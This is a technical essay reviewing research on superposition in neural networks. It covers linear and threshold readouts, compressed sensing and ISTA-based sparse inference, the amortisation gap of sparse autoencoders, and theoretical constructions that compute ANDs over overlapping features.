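The definition of linear superposition is easy to satisfy because it does not require more features than dimensions. The "cat" and "happy" directions from the first section qualify, since they overlap and a linear decoder reads both perfectly, even though the layer has room for them to be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore add a count of recoverable features per dimension. For the one-dimensional code with small p and any ε below ½, this count is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one.

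#### When a linear decoder suffices

The best linear autoencoder keeps the d principal components of the feature values, which are the d independent patterns of variation with the most variance. Its total squared error is the variance in the remaining patterns, so the error is zero if the covariance matrix of the features has rank d or less. This is the exact linear recovery mentioned in the first section.

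In that case the cross-talk adds exactly the (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ that is missing from the reading of feature i, because the network reads that feature with gain ‖wᵢ‖², which is typically below one. For example, if two features always have equal values and the network writes each with weight 1/√2 along the same line, each reading is ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals the true value. If the features are instead uncorrelated and have equal variance, all F patterns of variation matter equally, and a linear decoder loses F − d of them.

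Prieto and colleagues also calculate that the linear solution needs smaller weights than one that filters out cross-talk with a ReLU. Filtering requires each direction to have a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to about F, whereas the linear solution needs a total of only d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, should therefore push even a network with a ReLU towards the linear solution, and so should a small d.

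#### Experiments with correlated features

Their first experiment used 12 synthetic features with cyclic correlations, each correlating most with its neighbours in a ring. They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU at various widths d. The linear networks projected the features onto the main components of the ring at every width. The ReLU networks did the same for d below 6. From d = 6 to d = 10, the ReLU networks arranged the features in opposite pairs, and at d = 12 they gave every feature its own dimension. The switch at 6 makes sense because six dimensions are just enough to hold 12 features as six opposite pairs, one per dimension.

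The second experiment used real text from a collection of Wikipedia articles, divided into about 1.8 million samples of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs each. A list of 10,000 zeros and ones represents each sample, recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common function words, appear in it. The features are therefore known exactly, and their correlations come from real language.

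The directions for the twelve months overlapped in the trained network, but a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so the overlap did not prevent linear reading. This result is weaker evidence that correlations made linear reading possible, because the layer had far more than twelve dimensions, and overlapping directions can still be linearly independent.

Over the whole vocabulary, in a network with d = 800 and a recovery cutoff of R² = 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The linear group was smaller than the number of dimensions, and the nonlinearity brought the total to 4,595 words, or nearly six per dimension. The cutoff was lenient, since the linear decoder of the two opposite features, with its R² of ½, would just meet it.

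Correlation and filtering can also work together on a single word. The word "Beatles" was too rare for the network to give it a dimension almost to itself. The network hardly reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input, but R² rose above 0.5 on held-out text, where related words such as the band members' surnames accompany it. The context improved the reconstruction for 81% of the samples containing "Beatles". When similar contexts appeared without the word, the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

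I would hesitate to call this reading a stored value, because the network is partly predicting "Beatles" from the words around it. Testing each feature alone, as Prieto and colleagues did here, can distinguish prediction from storage, which an average R² over ordinary text cannot do.

The effects of width and weight decay matched the argument about weights. At d = 200 the word directions clustered by meaning. The clusters were weaker at d = 800, and weight decay brought them back. Groups of words also changed at different widths, with the months becoming nearly perpendicular as d grew while the Roman numerals still had an ordered, overlapping arrangement. The paper does not fully explain mathematically when each mechanism dominates, and its networks all read and write along the same directions.

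Structured arrangements can also arise without correlations. The months form a circle in these networks, as in language models. Networks trained on modular addition also form circles, even though their inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues attribute such shapes to numerical quantities that the network needs for its task and stores in a linearly readable form.

They tested this with a network that learned the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous US cities. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that carried the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%. This shows that the network depended on the information the probe had found. Most of the decoder comparisons in this section lack such causal evidence.

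### Does a cut-off reduce the number of dimensions needed?

Two results on presence recovery seem to conflict because they require the decoder to handle different inputs. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout barely reduces the number of dimensions it needs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* found that a simple cut-off identifies the active features even in codes so crowded that linear estimates of the feature values are almost worthless.

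#### Every sparse input

Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1. The decoder declares feature i present when rᵢ · h exceeds a cut-off tᵢ, and it must be right about every feature on every k-sparse input. For k below √F, they prove that this requires

d = Ω((k² / log k) · log(F/k)),

which is the same bound as for value recovery. The random construction from the previous section comes within about a factor of log k of it.

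The proof adapts the rank argument from the previous section. With every gain set to one, the reading of feature i is 0 on an empty input and 1 when feature i is active alone, so the cut-off must lie between 0 and 1. If d is too small, some feature i receives cross-talk of the same sign from k − 1 other features, with a total size greater than 1. If the cross-talk is positive, the decoder reports feature i when only those other features are active. If it is negative, the reading is below 0 when feature i is active along with them, so the decoder misses it.

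A bias and a ReLU can do no better than a plain threshold, because they never reverse the order of two readings.

The square-root relation between k and d also appears in measurements. For a given code, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* computes the largest k at which some direction and some cut-off can detect a feature on every k-sparse input. Detection fails once a weighted average of activation vectors with the feature equals a weighted average of activation vectors without it, because no flat boundary can then separate the two groups. A linear programme finds the exact k at which this first happens.

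In random codes with F = 2d, the failure point for the worst feature averaged 3.2, 4.4, 6.2 and 8.9 active features at d = 50, 100, 200 and 400. In a fit to these values, it grew as d to the power 0.498, almost exactly a square root, so doubling the number of active features takes about four times as many dimensions, at least over this range of widths.

#### Most random inputs

The same paper tested much more crowded random codes, with F = d², which gives 65,536 features at d = 256. Each trial used a new random code, with two randomly chosen features set to 1. Every feature was read along its own direction with a cut-off of ½. In at least 95% of 200 trials, the result was correct for all 65,536 features.

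The linear readings behind those decisions had a root-mean-square error of 0.0884 per feature, slightly above the theoretical minimum of 0.0882. This is small enough for the cut-off, since a false alarm requires an error of ½, more than five times the typical size. But the readings are very poor estimates of the full set of feature values. Their squared errors add up to about 512 over the 65,536 features, while the squared true values add up to 2, so guessing zero for every feature would make the total squared error 256 times smaller.

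Shrinking the readings helps only a little. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear decoder has an average R² of d/F, which is 1/256 here. The cut-off does much better because it replaces tens of thousands of small errors with exact zeros.

The experiment continued up to about a million features:

| d | F | Features active at once, with all features correct in at least 95% of trials |
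|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16,384 | 1 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 2 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 8 |

The theory behind these trials allows k to grow in proportion to d/log d, instead of roughly √d. For the case in the last row, Vompa's formula from the previous section gives about 1,100 dimensions at a 5% failure rate, close to the 1,024 used. The random construction that guarantees success on *every* input with eight active features would need about 14,000. The four widths are too few to establish a growth law, and the last row comes from only 50 trials.

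#### How both results can hold

The code in the last row succeeds on most random inputs but must fail on some inputs. By a rough calculation, someone who knew the code could construct such an input for practically any of the million features. Each feature overlaps with about a million others, and the overlaps are approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/32, so the eight largest average about 0.14. If exactly those eight features are active, their cross-talk adds up to more than 1, and the decoder reports the original feature even though it is absent.

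Eight features chosen at random almost never line up like this. Their contributions have mixed signs and typically add up to about 0.09. The theorem of Garg and colleagues is about inputs whose features do line up, and the trials measure how rarely that happens with a random input.

For a trained network, the result depends on which case its real inputs resemble. The failure rate in the trials is an average over both random codes and inputs. If that average is 1%, at most one random code in ten can fail on more than 10% of its inputs, so most random codes are individually reliable. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* points out that a guarantee for one fixed code needs further assumptions, which a trained network may not satisfy.

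A cut-off could work less well on ordinary text than on random sets of features. In the text experiments of Prieto and colleagues, the networks gave positively overlapping directions to words that occur together, so a passage about one topic produces cross-talk of the *same* sign on related words that are absent. The bias can compensate for some of this cross-talk, as it did for "Beatles", but we can't infer how much from success on random inputs.

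The acceptable error rate also depends on what follows the readout. A 5% failure rate may be fine for a one-off probe, but errors must be much rarer in a network that applies a threshold after each of many stages.

#### Choosing the cut-off

The cut-off of ½ was not the best choice in these trials. At d = 256, the decoder could handle two active features with a cut-off of ½, one with 0.4, and four with 0.6. A higher cut-off reduces false alarms but adds some risk of a miss. This trade is worthwhile because, with two features active, 65,534 absent features could each cause a false alarm and only two features could be missed.

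Detection also depends on the reading vectors, and those with the least mean-square cross-talk are not necessarily the best for detecting whether a feature is present. In random codes with d = 50 and F = 100, the linear programme showed that, on average, some direction and cut-off can detect even the worst feature on every input with three active features. But fixed linear readouts of such codes, with a cut-off of ½, got all the features right on only about 70% of random inputs with three active features.

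All of these results require active features to have some minimum strength. If a feature can be arbitrarily weak, an input that barely contains it is almost identical to an input without it, and no cut-off can reliably tell them apart. If cross-talk can shift the readout by up to c in either direction, a single cut-off is guaranteed to work only if every active feature is stronger than 2c.

Even when the cut-off finds exactly the right features, the values it leaves are inexact. In the trials with d = 256, the value read for each of the two active features includes cross-talk from the other, typically about 1/16 of the other's value. This error is harmless if every active feature is known to have value 1, but if the values can vary, correcting it requires calculating the active features' values together.

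## Reading by sparse inference

Calculating the active features' values together means solving h = Wx for x, the list of F feature values. This system has d equations, one per dimension, and F unknowns. When F exceeds d, some nonzero vectors n satisfy Wn = 0, and adding any multiple of n to one solution gives another, so the system has infinitely many solutions. For the three arrows at 120°, n is (1, 1, 1), which is why (1, 0, 0) and (1.2, 0.2, 0.2) gave the same activation vector.

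Only one solution, (1, 0, 0), has a single active feature. If every input is 1-sparse, that solution must be correct. *Compressed sensing*, a field of signal processing, studies when sparsity determines a unique solution and how to find it without trying every combination of features.

### When sparsity leaves one answer

Suppose two different k-sparse inputs gave the same activation vector. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and W would map it to zero. The k-sparse solution is therefore always unique if and only if every set of 2k writing directions is linearly independent.

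Any two of the three arrows are linearly independent, but all three are not, so uniqueness holds only for k = 1. With two active features, (1, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, −0.4) give the same activation vector. In the first section, sparse inference got this case right only because feature values could not be negative, which rules out the second solution.

Independence alone gives no protection against noise. A stronger condition, the *restricted isometry property*, requires W to roughly preserve the length of sparse vectors:

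(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every 2k-sparse x.

Any δ below 1 makes the k-sparse solution unique, and a smaller δ keeps the images of different inputs further apart. If two unit feature directions have a cosine of 0.9, δ is at least 0.9, because the vector with entries 1 and −1 on those two features has squared length 2 while its image has squared length 0.2.

### Basis pursuit

Trying every set of features is hopeless. A million features form about 10⁴⁴² sets of a hundred. *Basis pursuit* instead solves

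minimise Σᵢ |xᵢ| subject to Wx = h,

which is a linear programme and so has efficient algorithms.

The three arrows show why minimising a sum of absolute values favours sparse answers. The feature values (1, 0, 0) produce the same activation vector as (1 + t, t, t) for any t, and the absolute values of these entries sum to |1 + t| + 2|t|. Moving t slightly below zero shrinks the first term but increases the second by twice as much, so the minimum is at t = 0, which gives (1, 0, 0). Minimising the sum of *squares* over the same solutions gives t = −⅓ and the answer (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is the pseudoinverse readout.

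If the restricted isometry property holds with a small enough δ, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse input exactly. Random codes have the property with high probability once

d ≥ C · k · ln(F/k)

for some constant C. The logarithm makes sense as a count of possibilities, since the number of ways to choose k features out of F has a logarithm of about this size.

A trained network's code is not guaranteed to have the property. The networks of Prieto and colleagues gave related words strongly overlapping directions, which raises δ. Shi and colleagues note more generally that one has to check the property before applying the guarantee to a trained network.

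The equation h = Wx is also an assumption. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested it on an image network by adding the activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum approximated the vector for a picture containing both.

### ISTA, one iteration at a time

Real activations never match a sparse sum exactly, so decoders usually relax the constraint and minimise

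½‖h − Wx‖² + λ Σᵢ |xᵢ|,

where λ sets the price of activity. The *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA) does this by repeating two operations. A gradient step reads the part of h that the current estimate leaves unexplained and adds a fraction η of each reading to the estimate:

u = x + η Wᵀ(h − Wx).

Shrinkage then moves each entry of u towards zero by up to ηλ, without crossing zero. If feature values cannot be negative, this step is a ReLU with bias −ηλ, so xᵢ becomes max(0, uᵢ − ηλ).

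A plain ReLU missed feature 2 when the three arrows had true values (1, 0.4, 0). We can run sparse inference on the same example with η = ⅔, the largest standard step for this code, and λ = 0.03, so each shrinkage subtracts ηλ = 0.02.

| Iteration | After the gradient step | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533, −0.067, −0.467 | 0.513, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.704, 0.104, −0.296 | 0.684, 0.084, 0 |
| 3 | 0.790, 0.190, −0.210 | 0.770, 0.170, 0 |
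| 10 | 0.950, 0.350, −0.050 | 0.930, 0.330, 0 |

The estimate starts at zero, so the first gradient step scales the inner products 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7 by ⅔. Feature 2 has a negative reading and drops out, as before. But the second iteration subtracts 0.513 times the first arrow from h before reading the features again. This removes much of the negative cross-talk on feature 2, so its reading becomes positive.

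The estimates converge to (0.94, 0.34, 0). The right features are active, but the penalty has lowered each of their values by 0.06. Once the active set is known, an ordinary least-squares fit on those two features recovers 1 and 0.4.

FISTA adds momentum to ISTA and converges faster. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say it typically takes 100 to 300 iterations. LISTA, a network trained to imitate the iterations, can reach similar quality in 10 to 20 layers.

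### 920 dimensions against 20,000

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the decoders at F = 10⁶ and k = 100. The formula k ln(F/k) gives about 920 dimensions for sparse inference, and the formula (k²/ln k) · ln(F/k) gives about 20,000 for a linear readout. They note that a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between the two.

Both figures leave out the constants. In the paper's simulations, recovery became reliable at a constant of about 2, which raises 920 to roughly 1,840, still well below 4,096.

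The figure of 20,000 dimensions is much less certain. Garg and colleagues' theorem on value recovery does not apply at these numbers, because its condition on ε would require a tolerance above 2.2. Their bound for threshold readouts does apply. It also covers any linear readout with errors below ½, because thresholding such a readout at ½ detects whether a feature is present. But the bound's constant is unspecified, so 20,000 illustrates how the requirement grows and is not a proven minimum.

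The comparison is also between guarantees that hold for every sparse input. For one fixed set of a hundred active features and random directions, Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions for a linear readout with a tolerance of ½ and a 1% failure rate. That requirement grows in proportion to k, the number of active features, as the one for sparse inference does. The linear readout still needs about eight times as many dimensions because of constants and logarithms.

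### Replacing the search with one pass

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through its encoder. The first ISTA iteration from zero has the same form, with one inner product and one threshold per feature. Training can find better weights than that iteration uses, but the encoder still computes all feature activations at once, without subtracting one feature's contribution before computing another's.

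Statisticians call this *amortised inference*, because training does in advance a calculation that would otherwise be repeated for every input. The resulting loss of accuracy is the *amortisation gap*. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap cannot be zero if the encoder has to recover every sparse input exactly.

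To prove this, let M = RW, as in the section on linear readouts, and suppose that a ReLU follows each reading. When feature j is active alone, the ReLU must remove its contribution to the reading of every other feature i, so Mᵢⱼ cannot be positive. When features i and j are both active, the reading of i must still be exact, so Mᵢⱼ cannot be negative either. All cross-talk must therefore be zero, which makes M a diagonal matrix of rank F. This is impossible because the rank of M is at most d, which is less than F. Adding a bias does not change the conclusion.

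O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. They note that earlier work showed one-pass encoders can succeed with high probability on randomly drawn inputs when their weights start close to the right directions. The threshold trials in the previous section are consistent with both results.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, proved a related limit for noisy activations. If a feature's direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to some other feature's direction, no function of a single inner product can give the exact probability that the feature is present. They illustrate this with wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. A wet roof makes rain more likely and so the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is no different. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, and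 it requires weighing the evidence for one feature against the estimate of another. The result does not cover TopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest few readings on each input, because whether they keep one reading depends on the others.

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders with per-input search on synthetic data with F = 16, d = 8 and k = 3. They scored each method by matching its estimated features to the true ones and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale. When the methods were given the true directions, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and per-input search scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the directions, per-input search beat all the others by more than 10%.

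The methods ranked differently on activations from GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and colleagues asked a language model to describe each learned feature and then to predict from the description where the feature would be active. Features from per-input search scored about the same as those from the sparse autoencoder, with a median F1 of around 0.6, while those from the encoder with a hidden layer reached 0.83. The team suspects that it trained the search-based method poorly, so the result is weak evidence against search. It does show that adding a hidden layer to the encoder can raise the score substantially.

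Searching is slower than using a trained encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that adds one direction at a time and refits all the values after each addition. For a very sparse design, the search lowered relative error by 0.024 but ran 2.6 times slower than the encoder. For a standard autoencoder, it ran about 11,000 times slower.

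### Held-out combinations of features

An encoder might do worse when features from its training data appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations whose features they knew.

Their smallest case has three features in two dimensions. Training inputs contain features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3, and test inputs contain 1 and 3. A linear probe for feature 1 fits the training data well but fails on the new pair. With the three arrows, training inputs that contain feature 1 fill only 120° of the plane, which a straight boundary can cut off. The new pair widens this to 240°, and the first section showed that no threshold readout works for that range.

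The larger experiments had 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active, and random writing directions. The task was to tell whether feature 1 had a value above 0.5. In training, feature 1 appeared only alongside features from the first half of the list, and in the test only alongside features from the second half.

FISTA with the true directions was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activation vectors still contained the answer.

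The other methods had to learn from data. *Dictionary learning* estimates the code W (the estimate is the *dictionary*) by alternating between searching for feature values and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more features, its accuracy fell below the probe's. The probes did not generalise fully, but they were often the best option for someone who did not already know the code.

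Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations, and more training data helped them little. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, a thousand training samples raised the recovery score of dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98, but sparse autoencoders with a ReLU or TopK stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 with up to 100,000 samples.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

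Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary had failed by keeping each autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its one-pass encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, this should have fixed it, but recovery scores mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, whereas dictionary learning from scratch scored 0.75 to 0.95.

The learned directions were wrong, and correcting their lengths made no difference. With 5,000 features, their average cosine with the true directions was about 0.2 to 0.35, and conventional dictionary learning did no better at that size. A ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 features on inputs that had ten, and fewer than one in a hundred of the activated features were correct.

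The TopK autoencoder was an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and it scored about 0.87 on new combinations on its own. Starting dictionary learning from its directions saved about fifty rounds of updates. The advantage disappeared at 5,000 features.

The swap shows that a better search cannot repair a bad dictionary. The encoder may still have caused the problem, because each dictionary was trained together with its encoder. If the encoder activates the wrong features during training, the updates change the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the encoder in one appendix, where they vary the number of dimensions, but that comparison changes both the dictionary and the encoder.

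BeFOND, a method developed by Vafaii and colleagues, infers the features of each input without an encoder. It does this over repeated steps in which overlapping features suppress one another, then uses the results to update the dictionary. When the researchers removed the interactions between features, the learned directions got worse, and the damage grew with the overlap. This is direct evidence that poor inference during training can cause a poor dictionary.

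### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using either a language model's raw activations or the features that each method extracted from them.

| Model | Dictionary learning with FISTA | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, search beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. The average lead over raw activations was under 0.2 percentage points on both models, which is too small to matter much. The test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts. No public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural language, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only on synthetic data.

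Vafaii and colleagues summarise other attempts to add search to language-model dictionaries, which have had mixed results. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran extra ISTA steps on existing dictionaries. This improved reconstruction but barely changed probe scores. On Pythia-160M, it also improved several measures of how selective the features were. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B that pick one feature at a time and subtract it before picking the next. These reconstructed activations better than one-pass autoencoders but did worse on probing.

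On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers limited to one feature reached 78.9% accuracy with BeFOND, which had 524,288 learned features, and 77.4% with the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same amount of data. BeFOND's advantage was larger on an intervention test, where it scored 0.827 and the best such autoencoder scored 0.748. This test measures whether changing selected features alters one attribute of the model's answer without affecting others.

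BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns, using a rule meant to help rare features, so these gains are not due to search alone. Repeating the inference step is evidently not enough to outperform one-pass autoencoders, since a different iterative method in the same comparison scored below them on both tests.

### Does the network search too?

None of these experiments shows that a network reads its own features by sparse inference. The synthetic experiments don't include a network. Their activation vectors are random projections of made-up features, and no later layers process them.

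Researchers chose simple encoders partly because they worried that a more powerful method could extract features that the transformer itself does not use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction excessive, because many rounds of attention and other processing produce a transformer's activations, and they point to the interpretable features found by their larger encoder. But the complexity of that processing does not imply that later layers read the activations in a complex way, and a feature can have a clear description without affecting anything the model does.

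The intervention results on Gemma-2-2B are more relevant because they show that changing the extracted features changes the model's answers. They support the claim that the network uses the learned directions, but they do not show how later layers read those directions, since a network that took one inner product per feature would also respond to such a change.

A network would also need many layers to run sparse inference itself. Each iteration needs a matrix multiplication followed by a nonlinearity, which takes roughly one layer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 200 iterations to read activations from Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. Both models also need their layers for other computations. A learned shortcut such as LISTA would still take 10 to 20 iterations.

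Width is an even tighter constraint. ISTA keeps a separate estimate for every feature and applies shrinkage to each one, so implementing it directly takes F neurons per layer. A network that wide would have little need to overlap its features.

These objections apply to a full search over all features, but not to every joint decoder. A later layer may need only a few features, and the two-layer circuit in the first section recovered feature 2 of the three arrows with two neurons and a maximum. Shi and colleagues add that a layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately. A network might therefore combine several directions to compute the input for its next step without producing the list of feature values that an analyst wants. Whether it can do this for many features at once depends on how far those features can share neurons.

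## Theoretical networks that compute on overlapping features

A layer performs *computation in superposition* when it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse features than it has neurons. The usual test case is AND. If two features are each either 0 or 1, one neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. Every other yes-or-no function of the two features is a weighted sum of the features, their AND and a constant. For example, OR is x₁ + x₂ minus the AND.

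Storing features is easier than computing with them. If the number of active features is fixed, the width needed to store F features grows only with log F, and an analyst who reads the features out once can tolerate small errors. In a network, however, each layer passes its errors to the next. If two readings are each too high by 0.05, their AND can be too high by 0.1. An AND of two such results can be off by 0.2, and after four layers the error can reach 0.8, too large to tell 0 from 1. Each layer also adds cross-talk of its own. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects an earlier framework whose errors turned out, once recalculated, to grow too large over multiple layers.

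Two theoretical designs correct errors during the computation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that keeps every feature approximately readable by an inner product and uses additional layers to remove accumulated error. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes one that resets feature values to exactly 0 or 1 after each stage. With d neurons per layer, the first design handles about d^(3/2) features and the second nearly d².

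### ANDs from random wiring

Hänni and colleagues require every feature to be linearly accessible within ε. Requiring only a flat boundary between "present" and "absent" would be weaker, because inputs could lie arbitrarily close to it. Even with only such boundaries, a ReLU layer can make the AND of two features separable by a flat boundary in the paper's example, where the features are whether the coordinates u and v are positive. One ReLU layer followed by a linear readout can compute min(u, v), which is positive exactly when both coordinates are. The paper's claim that a ReLU layer may be unable to do this is therefore wrong as stated. But the minimum can be arbitrarily close to zero, so slight noise can flip the answer, which is enough to justify the stricter requirement.

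Their first construction gives each of the F input features its own input line. Each neuron connects to each feature with a small probability p, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. A neuron connected to features 1, 2, 5 and 9 therefore computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₅ + x₉ − 1),

which is positive when at least two of the four are active. This neuron is not specific to any pair, but the neurons connected to both feature 1 and feature 2 have only those two features systematically in common. The readout for "1 AND 2" averages these neurons.

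Suppose d = 10,000 and p = 0.05. About 25 neurons then connect to any given pair. If four features are active, the readout for "1 AND 2" has these average values:

| Active features | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and two others | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1 and three others | 0 | 0.15 |
| Four others | 0 | 0.01 |

The errors come from neurons that also connect to the other active features. These errors always raise the reading and are typically no larger than about kp. A smaller p would reduce them, but it would leave fewer neurons to average for each pair, since each pair has dp² of them. Setting p to about 1/√d times a power of log F keeps enough neurons for every pair and gives errors of about k/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

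For a fixed k, the width needed to read all F(F − 1)/2 ANDs to within ε grows only as log⁸F/ε². This growth rate is not a guide to practical widths. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸F is already 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

If the inputs are in superposition, the layer first has to read them. This doesn't require F extra neurons, because reading the features and wiring them to neurons are both linear steps, so their matrices can be multiplied into a single d × d matrix. However, each neuron then also adds up the reading errors of every absent feature it connects to. The same problem arises in the correction layer, where it determines how many features the design can handle.

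### The correction layer

The correction layer takes an activation vector whose readings are slightly off and produces a clean encoding of the same features. It works in three steps:

1. Read every feature with its existing reading vector.
2. Write every reading into a new random code, in which each feature has about √d neurons and a random weight of +1 or −1 on each.
3. Round each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

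The first two steps again combine into one d × d matrix. The third rounds each total with a staircase function, a sum of eight ReLUs per neuron. If all readings were exact, each total would be a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1, so rounding completely removes any noise below ⅓ on a neuron. If three or more active features share a neuron, its total may exceed the staircase's range, but this is rare when few features are active.

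If k is fixed and logarithms are ignored, the number of features follows from comparing the error the layer tolerates with the error it leaves behind.

With √d neurons per feature, each neuron receives readings from F√d/d = F/√d features. If each reading is off by about ε, the random signs make the errors partly cancel, and their total is about ε√(F/√d). For this to stay below a constant, we need

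ε ≲ d^(1/4) / F^(1/2).

After rounding, the activation vector is clean, but reading it still produces cross-talk because the new code overlaps. Two random sets of √d neurons share about one neuron, so one active feature adds about 1/√d to the reading of another. The next stage can tolerate this only if

d^(−1/2) ≲ d^(1/4) / F^(1/2), which gives F ≲ d^(3/2).

For d = 10,000, this formula gives an estimate of a million features. But each neuron would receive 10,000 readings with errors of about 0.01, and the total noise would be about 1, three times what the rounding can remove. With 20,000 features, the noise is about 0.14, and rounding gives the right result on about 98% of neurons. The omitted constants and logarithms therefore make a large difference at this width.

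The AND layer for superposed inputs has the same limit, which agrees with the width of about F^(2/3) in the paper's abstract. One of the paper's theorems instead gives a width of about √F, which the wiring described above does not seem to achieve. A separate result in the paper, for randomly initialised layers, allows even smaller widths.

Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to imitate a Boolean circuit, which consists of layers of logic gates. They state that a neural network of width about F^(2/3)k² can imitate a circuit with F gates per layer, at most k of them active at a time, using two network layers per circuit layer. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of F.

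The paper's proof of this theorem is only a few lines long and is a sketch. The supporting proofs are longer but unfinished in places. The correction-layer proof breaks off mid-sentence, then covers the same point again in different notation. The AND-layer proof handles features that take part in many gates by splitting the gates into manageable groups, but the existence of such a split is asserted without proof. The error calculation above makes the scale plausible, but the paper does not fully prove the result for deep networks.

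### Restoring exact values after each stage

Adler and Shavit's network computes the AND of each pair in an arbitrary list of F pairs of input features. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and the main construction assumes that at most two input features are active.

Its code uses far fewer neurons per feature, writing each feature with weight 1 to a random set of about log F neurons. A readout averages the neurons in that set. The average is about 1 for an active feature and at most about 1/log F for an absent one, because the absent feature's set shares at most a few neurons with the set of any active feature. A cut-off at ½ therefore recovers every feature exactly.

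To compute the ANDs, the network gives each output its own random set of about log F neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an *output channel*. For the output "3 AND 8", it reads features 3 and 8 from the incoming code and writes both onto that output's channel. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the channel have value 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise, apart from noise. The network then averages each channel and writes the result into a new code. Finally, a few layers of biases and ReLUs turn neuron values below ½ into 0 and values near 1 into 1. As in the other design, reading and writing combine into d × d matrices, so no layer needs F neurons.

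The size of the noise determines the width. A neuron has probability p of belonging to a feature's set, with p about log F/d, so it receives readings from about pF features. When one feature is active, an absent feature has an average reading of p. The noise on a neuron is therefore about

p²F ≈ F log²F / d²,

which is small enough to remove if d is a sufficiently large multiple of √F log F. The design can therefore handle about d²/log²d features. Since each stage ends in an exact code, any number of stages can follow one another without accumulating error.

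Inputs that take part in many ANDs need separate treatment. If an input appears in F^(1/4) outputs, the network writes it on about √d neurons, up to logarithms. Two such inputs overlap by chance on only a few neurons, so few neurons wrongly detect a pair. Inputs that appear in more outputs would overlap too much, but there can be at most 2F^(3/4) of them, so the network can give each one a single reusable random code, as in the Hänni design. Outputs that combine the two kinds of input need a third method, which includes a special gate that detects when two heavily used inputs are active together.

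The main weakness is that the required width grows exponentially with the number of active features, k, rising by a factor of about k2^k log F. For k = 10, this factor exceeds 10,000 even before multiplying by log F, whereas the corresponding factor in the Hänni circuit theorem is k², or 100.

### A lower bound in bits

Adler and Shavit also prove that no design can do much better on this task, with an argument that counts possible tasks. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any list of F ANDs, with its parameters determining which list. Even one fixed set of F pairs can be listed in F! different orders. Each order puts the answers in different output positions and so defines a different function. The parameters must distinguish all of these functions, which for almost all of them takes at least

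log₂(F!) ≈ F log₂F − 1.44F bits.

For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. A network with a constant number of d × d layers and a constant number of bits per weight holds a number of bits proportional to d². Hence

F = O(d²/log d).

For example, a network with two layers of width 4,096 and eight bits per weight holds about 268 million bits, enough for at most 12 million features by this count. The construction falls short of the general bound by a factor of log d.

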